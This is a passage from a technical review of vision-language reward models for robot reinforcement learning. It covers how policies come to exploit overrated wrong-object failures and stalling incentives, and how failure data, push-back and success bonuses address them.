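Robometer gave the starting policy's successes an average score of 0.64 and its wrong-object failures 0.61, and both became more common during training. In Luo and colleagues' explanation, an outcome becomes more common if it scores higher than the executions it can replace. On the drawer task, opening the wrong drawer can replace any other execution, and the average score over all executions was only 0.32.

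The rule comes from a common training objective, which maximizes reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The best policy under this objective multiplies the starting probability of each execution by exp(score/β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. A larger β means a stronger penalty, so the policy changes less.

Suppose a policy stalls in 70% of its attempts, opens the wrong drawer in 15% and succeeds in 15%. With invented scores and β = 0.5, training changes the shares as follows:

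| Outcome | Score | Share before | exp(score/β) | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled attempt | 0.1 | 70% | 1.22 | 44% |
| Wrong drawer | 0.6 | 15% | 3.32 | 25% |
| Success | 0.7 | 15% | 4.06 | 31% |

The average score before training is 0.265. Wrong-drawer attempts and successes both score well above that, so training makes both more common and stalled attempts less common. The share of wrong-drawer attempts rises by ten percentage points, even though the reward model ranks all three outcomes correctly.

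The effect depends on the starting policy as well as the scores. If the policy had succeeded 75% of the time and stalled 10%, the average score would be 0.625, and wrong-drawer attempts would become slightly less common. The same reward model can therefore harm a weak policy without harming a strong one.

Episodes from a second drawer layout, with a different starting policy, fit this explanation. Luo and colleagues compared episodes with the same starting conditions before and after training with Robometer. Of the attempts that had opened neither drawer far enough before training, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures.

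When training optimizes the reward more strongly, the highest scores matter more than the average. If wrong-object failures get the highest scores, they start to replace successes too. This happened in a simpler setup, where the policy could only choose among 24 fixed noise inputs, each producing a particular way of moving. In one run, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64, and wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54.

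The formula is exact only for this objective, and it describes only changes in how often existing behaviours occur. Real fine-tuning can also produce behaviour that the starting policy never showed.

### A prediction made before training

Luo and colleagues worked out the rule's predictions for these Robometer drawer runs after training. They fixed their predictions for a stacking task in advance, which makes it a stricter test. The robot has to put a bright red cube on a wooden block while another cube lies nearby. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so the alternative to stacking the right cube was stacking the wrong one. The rule therefore compares the scores of these two outcomes.

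Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from the lower of the two positions, whichever cube it was. Position affected the score more than the choice of cube did when the wrong cube was nearly the same red as the right one. When the wrong cube was blue, Robometer gave clearly higher scores to stacks made with the right one.

| Wrong cube during training | Prediction | Wrong stacks before | Wrong stacks after |
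|---|---|---|---|
| Near-red, lower position | Increase | 20% | 69% |
| Near-red, upper position | No increase | 18% | 0% |
| Near-red or blue, lower position | No increase | 18% | 0% |

In the third setup, the policy chose the same position for both colours, and the blue cases shifted its choice toward the right cube. Training on the simulator's success signal eliminated wrong stacks even in the first setup, where training against Robometer made them much more common.

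The predictions depended on knowing which executions compete. In the second setup, wrong stacks scored 0.52 on average and all attempts scored 0.34, so comparing the two, as on the drawer task, would have given the wrong prediction of an increase. Applying the rule to a new task therefore requires knowing how the policy makes its choices.

The rule also provides a fairly easy check before training, which is to run the starting policy, label the outcomes and compare their average scores. This took 120 to 512 executions in these studies. The prediction was right in all nine studies, and in seven it was made before training. But the studies cover only two tasks, and the check requires someone to know which failure to look for.

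### The same policies on a physical robot

Luo and colleagues then ran the drawer policies on a real Franka arm, with no further training, in a setup that matched the simulation. They also tested policies trained with a repaired reward. To compute this reward, they took each finished simulated execution, put every object the instruction didn't name back where it started, and rendered the images again. Robometer scored the new images, so pulling out the upper drawer no longer earned any reward.

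| Training reward | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's measurement | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer, other objects put back | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Each row covers 120 trials. The gap in wrong-object failures between Robometer and the simulator's measurement is 14.2 points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25. The success rates of the three trained groups are too close to tell apart.

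The problem also occurs with real images, so simulation doesn't fully explain it. When Robometer scored videos of the starting policy's real-world trials, wrong-object failures averaged 0.59 and successes only 0.34, though the sample was just 10 failures and 13 successes.

The repair needs a simulator that can move objects back, so it wouldn't work for training directly on a real robot. Training with a simpler rule, which gave no reward if any other drawer moved more than 1 mm, cut successes from 88 to 25 out of 512. Nearly all the starting policy's successes had nudged another drawer.

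### How close were the instruction negatives?

Robometer and RoboReward both trained on instruction negatives, which can include exactly this mistake. For example, a video of the middle drawer opening counts as a failure when paired with the instruction "open the top drawer". It is unclear how often such pairs occurred in training.

Liang and colleagues do not say that the two videos in Robometer's different-task pairs must show the same scene or the same action, so a drawer video could be paired with one of wiping a table. They also trained Robometer on data that came closer to matching in this way, including RoboReward's relabelled videos and a collection chosen partly because its scenes often contain several candidate objects, such as a lighter and a darker tray.

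RoboReward's new instructions could name a different object only at grade 1 or 2. Lee and colleagues applied this limit even to another instance of the same object, such as an "upper cabinet door" in place of a "cabinet". Instructions about the wrong drawer also had to pass the check, whose rules on wrong objects conflict, and it is unclear how many did.

So neither model was sure to get many examples of the right action on the wrong object in the same scene. Luo and colleagues recommend adding such examples, which might fix the problem, but the experiments didn't include a reward model retrained with them. The weakness might instead come from Qwen3-VL, which underlies both reward models. Luo and colleagues cite earlier evidence that vision-language models handle spatial references poorly.

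Robometer can tell some objects and tasks apart. Given two videos of different tasks in new scenes, it picked the one that matched the instruction 97.6% of the time. Liang and colleagues also used it to train a policy on a real robot. Success at one task rose from 20% to 85%, and they report that the policy learned to avoid moving the wrong object. A policy trained with RoboReward's smaller model reached 55%, partly because that model often gave top marks for picking up the wrong object. The drawers and the near-red cube are probably harder because the objects look so alike, and randomly chosen instruction negatives would rarely require a model to tell them apart.

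### Earning more by not finishing

In the main drawer experiments, the policy received its reward only at the end. Many methods instead give the policy the progress score at every step, which can reward a robot for not finishing, even if every score is correct.

Suppose an episode of our cup task ends when the robot succeeds, or after 50 steps. A robot that finishes in ten steps receives a total reward of 0.1 + 0.2 + … + 1.0 = 5.5. Another robot does the same for nine steps, then holds the drawer almost shut until step 50. Its total is 4.5 + 41 × 0.9 = 41.4.

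RoboLongR gives rewards this way, with no bonus for success. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this can favour long, unfinished executions over completing the task early, and that correcting the reward model during practice doesn't remove the incentive. RoboLongR's policies still improved a lot despite this incentive.

Discounting, which multiplies a reward by a factor γ for each step of delay, doesn't solve the problem by itself. With γ = 0.99, the value Chen and colleagues use, earning 0.9 per step indefinitely is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.99) = 90, while finishing is worth 1.

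A success bonus helps if it is large enough. In the 50-step example without discounting, the bonus has to exceed 35.9 for finishing at step 10 to beat never finishing. Even then, the robot would earn most by waiting until step 50 and finishing at the last moment. Discounting makes that delay costly:

| Bonus | Finish now | Wait one step, then finish (γ = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 51 | 0.9 + 0.99 × 51 = 51.4 |
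| 200 | 201 | 0.9 + 0.99 × 201 = 199.9 |

The robot still gets more reward by waiting when the bonus is 50, but with a bonus of 200, which ReWiND uses in simulation, it gets more by finishing at once.

The problem arises because the episode ends at success, so a robot that finishes the task stops receiving reward. If the episode continued and the finished task kept giving a reward of 1.0 per step, finishing at step 10 would give a total reward of 45.5 by step 50, compared with 41.4 for holding the drawer almost shut.

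Early termination works better when every step carries a penalty. In the published recipe for training policies with Robometer, the reward for each step is −1 plus the progress score. When the model's probability of success exceeds 0.6, the robot receives 0 for that step and the episode ends. The total reward is then −4.5 for finishing the cup task in ten steps and −8.6 for holding the drawer almost shut until step 50.

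But this recipe relies on Robometer to recognize success. Luo and colleagues applied the 0.6 threshold to drawer episodes from the simpler setup with 24 noise inputs. 89% of wrong-object failures met the threshold, but only 73% of successes did. The failures also met it earlier, on average at step 236 of 300 instead of step 295, so opening the wrong drawer often avoided more step penalties than opening the right one. When they fine-tuned the original drawer policy with the recipe's total as its reward, success rose by 5.7 points and wrong-object failures by 11.1.

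## What do real failures add?

The policies that Luo and colleagues trained against the reward model Robometer kept opening the wrong drawer. Each of those episodes recorded a failure that Robometer overrates. Editing a successful demonstration can't produce that recording, because the wrong drawer never moves in the demonstration. Tian and colleagues argue that reward models need many more real failures like these.

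### Putting failures in the prompt

Tian and colleagues tested this idea without training a model. They used GVL, which prompts a vision-language model to score shuffled frames, because its prompt can include examples of failure. They ran GVL on GPT-5 and repeated their comparison with human rankings of RoboArena rollouts.

They tried three kinds of prompt:

- **Text:** RoboArena's evaluators write comments on the rollouts. A language model condensed these into a short description of how each task tends to fail, such as grasping the right object but not releasing it.
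- **Text and video:** Frames from a real rollout illustrated each description.
- **Text, video and scores:** The failed rollout also came with a score for every frame.

RoboArena has no frame-by-frame scores, so GVL had to generate them. The researchers ran GVL ten times on two rollouts that an evaluator had compared, and kept scores whose totals ranked the rollouts in the same order as the evaluator had. They then used the worse rollout and its scores as the example in the prompt.

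Adding real failures to GVL's prompt as text alone made almost no difference. Adding video improved accuracy by about 8% on picking and placing and on pushing and pulling, where failures such as taking the wrong object are easy to see. Video didn't help enough on the harder tasks, but adding scores improved accuracy by about 10% even on pouring and tool use. In one rollout, the robot drops a wiper at frame 20, and GVL's score fell sharply then only when the prompt included a scored failure.

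One objection to collecting failures is that vision-language models have already trained on plenty of accidents from the web. Tian and colleagues reply that this material doesn't show which robot behaviour people would mark down. Their text result gives the reply some support, since a written description of a failure was not enough for GPT-5 to recognize it on video.

The larger gains are harder to interpret. The scored examples contain human preferences as well as failures, so either could have helped. The examples also came from the same tasks as the test. The paper mentions removing from the test set the rollout that supplied Robo-Dopamine's goal image, but doesn't mention removing these examples. The paper also has no comparison with a prompt showing a successful rollout. Ma and colleagues had found that a worked example of a success helps GVL, so some of the improvement may come from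 seeing any example of the task.

Tian and colleagues also didn't retrain a reward model, or add real failures to one trained on synthetic negatives. Their experiment therefore doesn't show whether real failures would improve ReWiND, or how many it would need.

Robometer's ablations come closer, because Liang and colleagues retrained their model with and without failed attempts. The version trained with failures ranked executions better. On two simulated tasks, reinforcement learning was also faster with its scores than with scores from the versions without failures or with a success signal alone.

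RoboReward provides some contrary evidence. When Lee and colleagues removed the synthetic negatives but kept RoboArena's real failures, the model's error stayed low on RoboArena but rose sharply across all sources. Real failures from one collection may therefore not teach a model to grade robots in other collections. However, most of the failures there were synthetic, which favours models trained on synthetic negatives.

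### Marking the moment of a retry

Some successful demonstrations already contain real failures. For example, an operator may close the gripper beside the cup, notice the miss, open the gripper and try again. The formula t/T keeps raising the target during the miss, so a model trained on it learns to score the miss as progress.

*Beyond Monotonic Progress* (Qin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses these retries as training data. Its method, ReTVL, needs one label per retry, marking when the correction starts. The score should fall as the robot approaches that point and rise again as the correction takes effect.

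They turn this into a preference loss on pairs of moments from the same recording:

−w × log σ((V⁺ − V⁻) / 0.1)

V⁺ is the score that should be higher, V⁻ is the score that should be lower, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). Suppose the model scores the approach to the cup at 0.45 and the start of the retry at 0.50. Without the weight w, the loss is 0.97. If the model lowers the second score to 0.35, the loss falls to 0.31. The weight w shrinks with distance from the retry, because the correct score is less clear further away.

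Frames outside these short windows keep their t/T targets, and a failed recording gets a target of zero at its end. Qin and colleagues trained on 30 recordings of each of four real-robot tasks and tested on 20 others. The last two columns of the table give the share of retries where the average score in the second before or after was higher than at the retry itself.

| Scorer | Correlation with frame order | Higher before the retry | Higher after the retry |
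|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time (by definition) | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 |
| Robometer | 0.994 | 0.086 | 0.828 |
| RECAP-Value | 0.985 | 0.296 | 0.854 |
| ReTVL | 0.987 | 0.740 | 0.967 |

Robometer's results were close to those of a clock. Its score was usually still rising just after the operator made a mistake, even though Robometer had trained on rewound videos and failed attempts.

The gap between Robometer and ReTVL overstates the value of the retry labels, though. Qin and colleagues built ReTVL by fine-tuning Robometer on these four tasks, but they used Robometer unchanged. RECAP-Value is a fairer comparison because it also starts from Robometer and trains on the same tasks, but it learns only from progress toward success. The test also measures the same dip in the score that ReTVL is trained to produce.

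How the labels are used in the loss also matters. In one ablation, Qin and colleagues replaced the preference loss with regression on progress targets that dipped around each retry. The share of retries preceded by a higher score fell from 0.740 to 0.486. They suggest that the model had fitted the shape of the dips without learning what a mistake looks like.

They then used the scores to train policies by imitation, giving less weight to moments with little or no predicted progress. Across 80 trials, the policies succeeded 64 times with ReTVL's weights, 50 times with RECAP-Value's and 33 times with equal weights. On one task, which was almost the same as our cup task but used a cylinder instead of a cup, the success rates were 60%, 40% and 10%, respectively.

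Labeling was quick, taking annotators an average of 43 seconds per recording. Three people marking the same retry differed by only 0.19 seconds on average. They agreed much less about when the mistake had begun or when the recovery was complete, so ReTVL doesn't use labels for those moments.

Qin and colleagues label as retries only small mistakes that the operator goes on to fix. They exclude collisions, corrections that don't work, actions on the wrong object (such as opening the wrong drawer), and objects that fall out of reach (such as a cup that rolls under the table).

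### Negative targets for failed recordings

*Motus2* (Bi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) covers some of these harder cases. It trains one network to propose actions, predict what the camera will see, and score the outcome. The network learns which actions to take only from curated successes. Failed recordings train its prediction and scoring, so it can learn from a fumbled grasp without learning to repeat it.

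The score applies to a short segment of video. If a segment of length Δt starts at time t in a successful recording of length T, its target is

Δt / (T − t)

which is the share of the remaining time that the segment covers. Segments from failed human-operated attempts get the same number with a minus sign, as do recordings of unrelated behaviour. In a ten-frame recording, a two-frame segment starting at frame 2 has a target of 0.25 if the attempt succeeded and −0.25 if it failed. For a segment starting at frame 8, the targets are 1 and −1.

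This rule penalizes everything in a failed attempt, including the parts that went well. If the robot opens the drawer correctly and then drops the cup, the opening still gets a negative target. The formula keeps early targets small, which reduces the problem somewhat, but with equal numbers of successes and failures, the targets for identical drawer openings would still average zero.

The trained model seems to avoid this in the examples that Bi and colleagues show. In one failed attempt, the robot had to put a phone in a box and close the lid. The score rose to 0.60 once the phone was in the box, then fell to −0.26 as the robot repeatedly failed to close the lid. In a failed attempt to cut reeds, the score reached 0.27 in the cutting phase, then dropped to −0.39 within two seconds when the first cut lifted the reed instead of severing it.

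These are good responses to real failures that run forward in time, but they come from four failed attempts, one per task. Bi and colleagues also used the scores to improve a policy, which raised its successes on two tasks from 26 to 29 out of 40. They didn't train a version without the failed recordings, so it is unknown how much the negative targets contributed.

### Using the policy's own attempts

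Reinforcement learning produces failures anyway, so collecting them takes no extra work. They are also the policy's closed-loop failures, which synthetic negatives may not resemble. Several methods therefore keep training the reward model during reinforcement learning, using the policy's rollouts as negatives.

*PROGRESSOR* (Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a version called push-back. Its reward model estimates how far along an image is from a starting image to a goal image. For images from the policy's rollouts, the training target is 0.9 times the model's current estimate. An image that scores 0.6 gets a target of 0.54. If the model fits each new target exactly, the score falls to 0.21 after ten rounds.

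Expert videos keep their normal targets, which protects images that appear in both. Suppose an image has a correct score of y and appears equally often in expert videos and rollouts. With a squared-error loss, its score s settles where

s = (y + 0.9s) / 2

which gives s = 0.91y. The method therefore lowers the scores of unfamiliar images much more than those of images that look like expert behaviour.

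*ProgAgent* (Tan, Adineera and Kim, 2026) instead pushes the scores toward an uncertain prior. Its model outputs a mean and a spread for each progress estimate. For the policy's rollouts, training pulls the mean toward zero and the spread toward a large value, so that the estimates become less certain for behaviour that is absent from the expert demonstrations.

The large spread also weakens the pull on the mean, because the loss divides the squared error by the square of the spread. If the prior's spread is three times the model's own, the target of zero has a ninth of the weight of an expert target. An image common to both sources would then settle at 1/(1 + 1/9), or 90%, of its correct score.

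ProgAgent's policy is rewarded for changes in the score, so it gets no reward for holding the drawer almost shut. Tan and colleagues tested the agent on a series of simulated tasks. They report that without push-back, success on the last task, closing a window, and average performance over all the tasks both dropped substantially. They attribute this to undeservedly high scores for unfamiliar states.

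Neither method checks whether a rollout succeeded. This hardly matters early in training, when almost every rollout fails. Later, the reward model also learns to lower its scores for good behaviour. Ayalew and colleagues saw signs of this on a simple reaching task. The policy did well after a tenth of its training, but its return then declined. The decline was smaller without push-back. They suspect that the method had begun to penalize behaviour close to the expert's.

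RoboLongR avoids penalizing successes by using a success signal at the end of each episode. It corrects the reward only after three failures in a row with scores above 0.65. Removing this correction lowered the average success rate of Chen and colleagues' policies from 31.8% to 28.4%, which is still above ReWiND's 22.6%. The correction therefore accounts for less than half of RoboLongR's advantage.

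The correction is also slow to react to an occasional exploit, because any other kind of episode resets the count. Suppose a policy opens the wrong drawer in a quarter of its attempts, and no other failure scores above 0.65. The chance that three given attempts all open the wrong drawer is 0.25³, or about 1.6%. The correction therefore acts mainly once the failure is common.

A success signal shows that an attempt failed but not where it went wrong. Suppose our robot opens the drawer and places the cup correctly, then fails to close the drawer. The score reaches 0.7, so after three such attempts RoboLongR trains the reward model toward zero on every frame, including the seven that were right. The policy then gets less reward for steps it has already learned, and may stop doing them.

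Chen and colleagues acknowledge this problem and warn that the reward can drift. The correction uses only the failed attempts, so it lacks the expert videos that keep the score high for a correctly placed cup in PROGRESSOR and ProgAgent. However, each correction is a single training step, which limits how much it can change the reward. The improvement in success also suggests that the benefits outweighed the harm on these tasks.

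Other labels distort partial progress less. ReTVL sets the target to zero only at the end of a failed recording, and Robometer usually learns only that a failed attempt ranks below a better one. RoboLongR could in principle do something similar, but someone would have to find the point where each attempt went wrong, or the model would have to infer it from comparisons.

### The argument over collecting failures

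Tian and colleagues want companies and laboratories to release failure datasets on the scale of today's large demonstration collections. They don't think this necessarily means causing accidents, because robots already fail during testing, debugging and everyday use, and researchers could stop throwing those recordings away. They think the most useful recordings show failures that are unsafe, or that look like progress even though a person would reject them.

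They also call for better synthetic failures, made with simulators and video-generating world models, to complement real ones. Simulators are poor at reproducing complicated contact and rare events. They propose a loop in which real failures improve the simulator, the simulator generates more varied failures for training the reward model, and further use of the robot reveals what is still missing.

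The main objection to recording real failures is the effort it takes. Zhang and colleagues designed ReWiND to need few demonstrations, and they see deliberate failures as a heavy burden on the people who record them. A shared dataset would spread this work, but it wouldn't show a new user's kitchen or robot. ReWiND performed much worse without demonstrations from the robot's own surroundings, so failures recorded elsewhere may also be of limited use.

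Tian and colleagues partly answer this objection, because they call for keeping failures that already exist, which doesn't require anyone to fail on purpose. Annotating small mistakes can also take under a minute per recording, as it did in ReTVL. There is therefore a strong case for keeping these recordings. Deliberately staging failures is harder to justify, because synthetic negatives can supply some of the same contrasts with almost no effort, and nobody has shown how many real failures it takes to do better.

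Others argue that collecting failures can never cover everything that might go wrong, especially around people, where many failures are too dangerous to stage. They would rather have the reward model estimate its own uncertainty, so that a robot could ignore a high score with high uncertainty.

Tian and colleagues reply that uncertainty estimates need failures as well. A useful estimate has to reflect how often the model gives a failure a high score, and nobody can measure that on a dataset of successes. The model may also be confidently wrong about failures that look familiar, because a robot opening the wrong drawer moves much like one opening the right drawer. Uncertainty seems more promising for strange scenes, and ProgAgent uses it for those.

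Others would write down what counts as success instead of learning a reward. Signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions that change over time, can express a rule such as "the cup must be in the drawer before the drawer closes, and must never touch the floor". Such a rule needs far less training data, and when it gives a wrong answer, a person can find out why.

However, specified rewards have been hard to extend to the variety of the real world. Someone has to anticipate each condition, and the robot has to determine from its cameras whether it holds. Even a sensible rule can be too strict. Luo and colleagues' rule against moving any other drawer sharply reduced successes. Tian and colleagues expect the two approaches to work together, with rules that operate on what pretrained models have learned to recognize. For our robot, a written rule could require the cup to go in before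 the drawer closes, while a learned model judges whether the cup is in the drawer. That model would still need to learn what a missed placement looks like.
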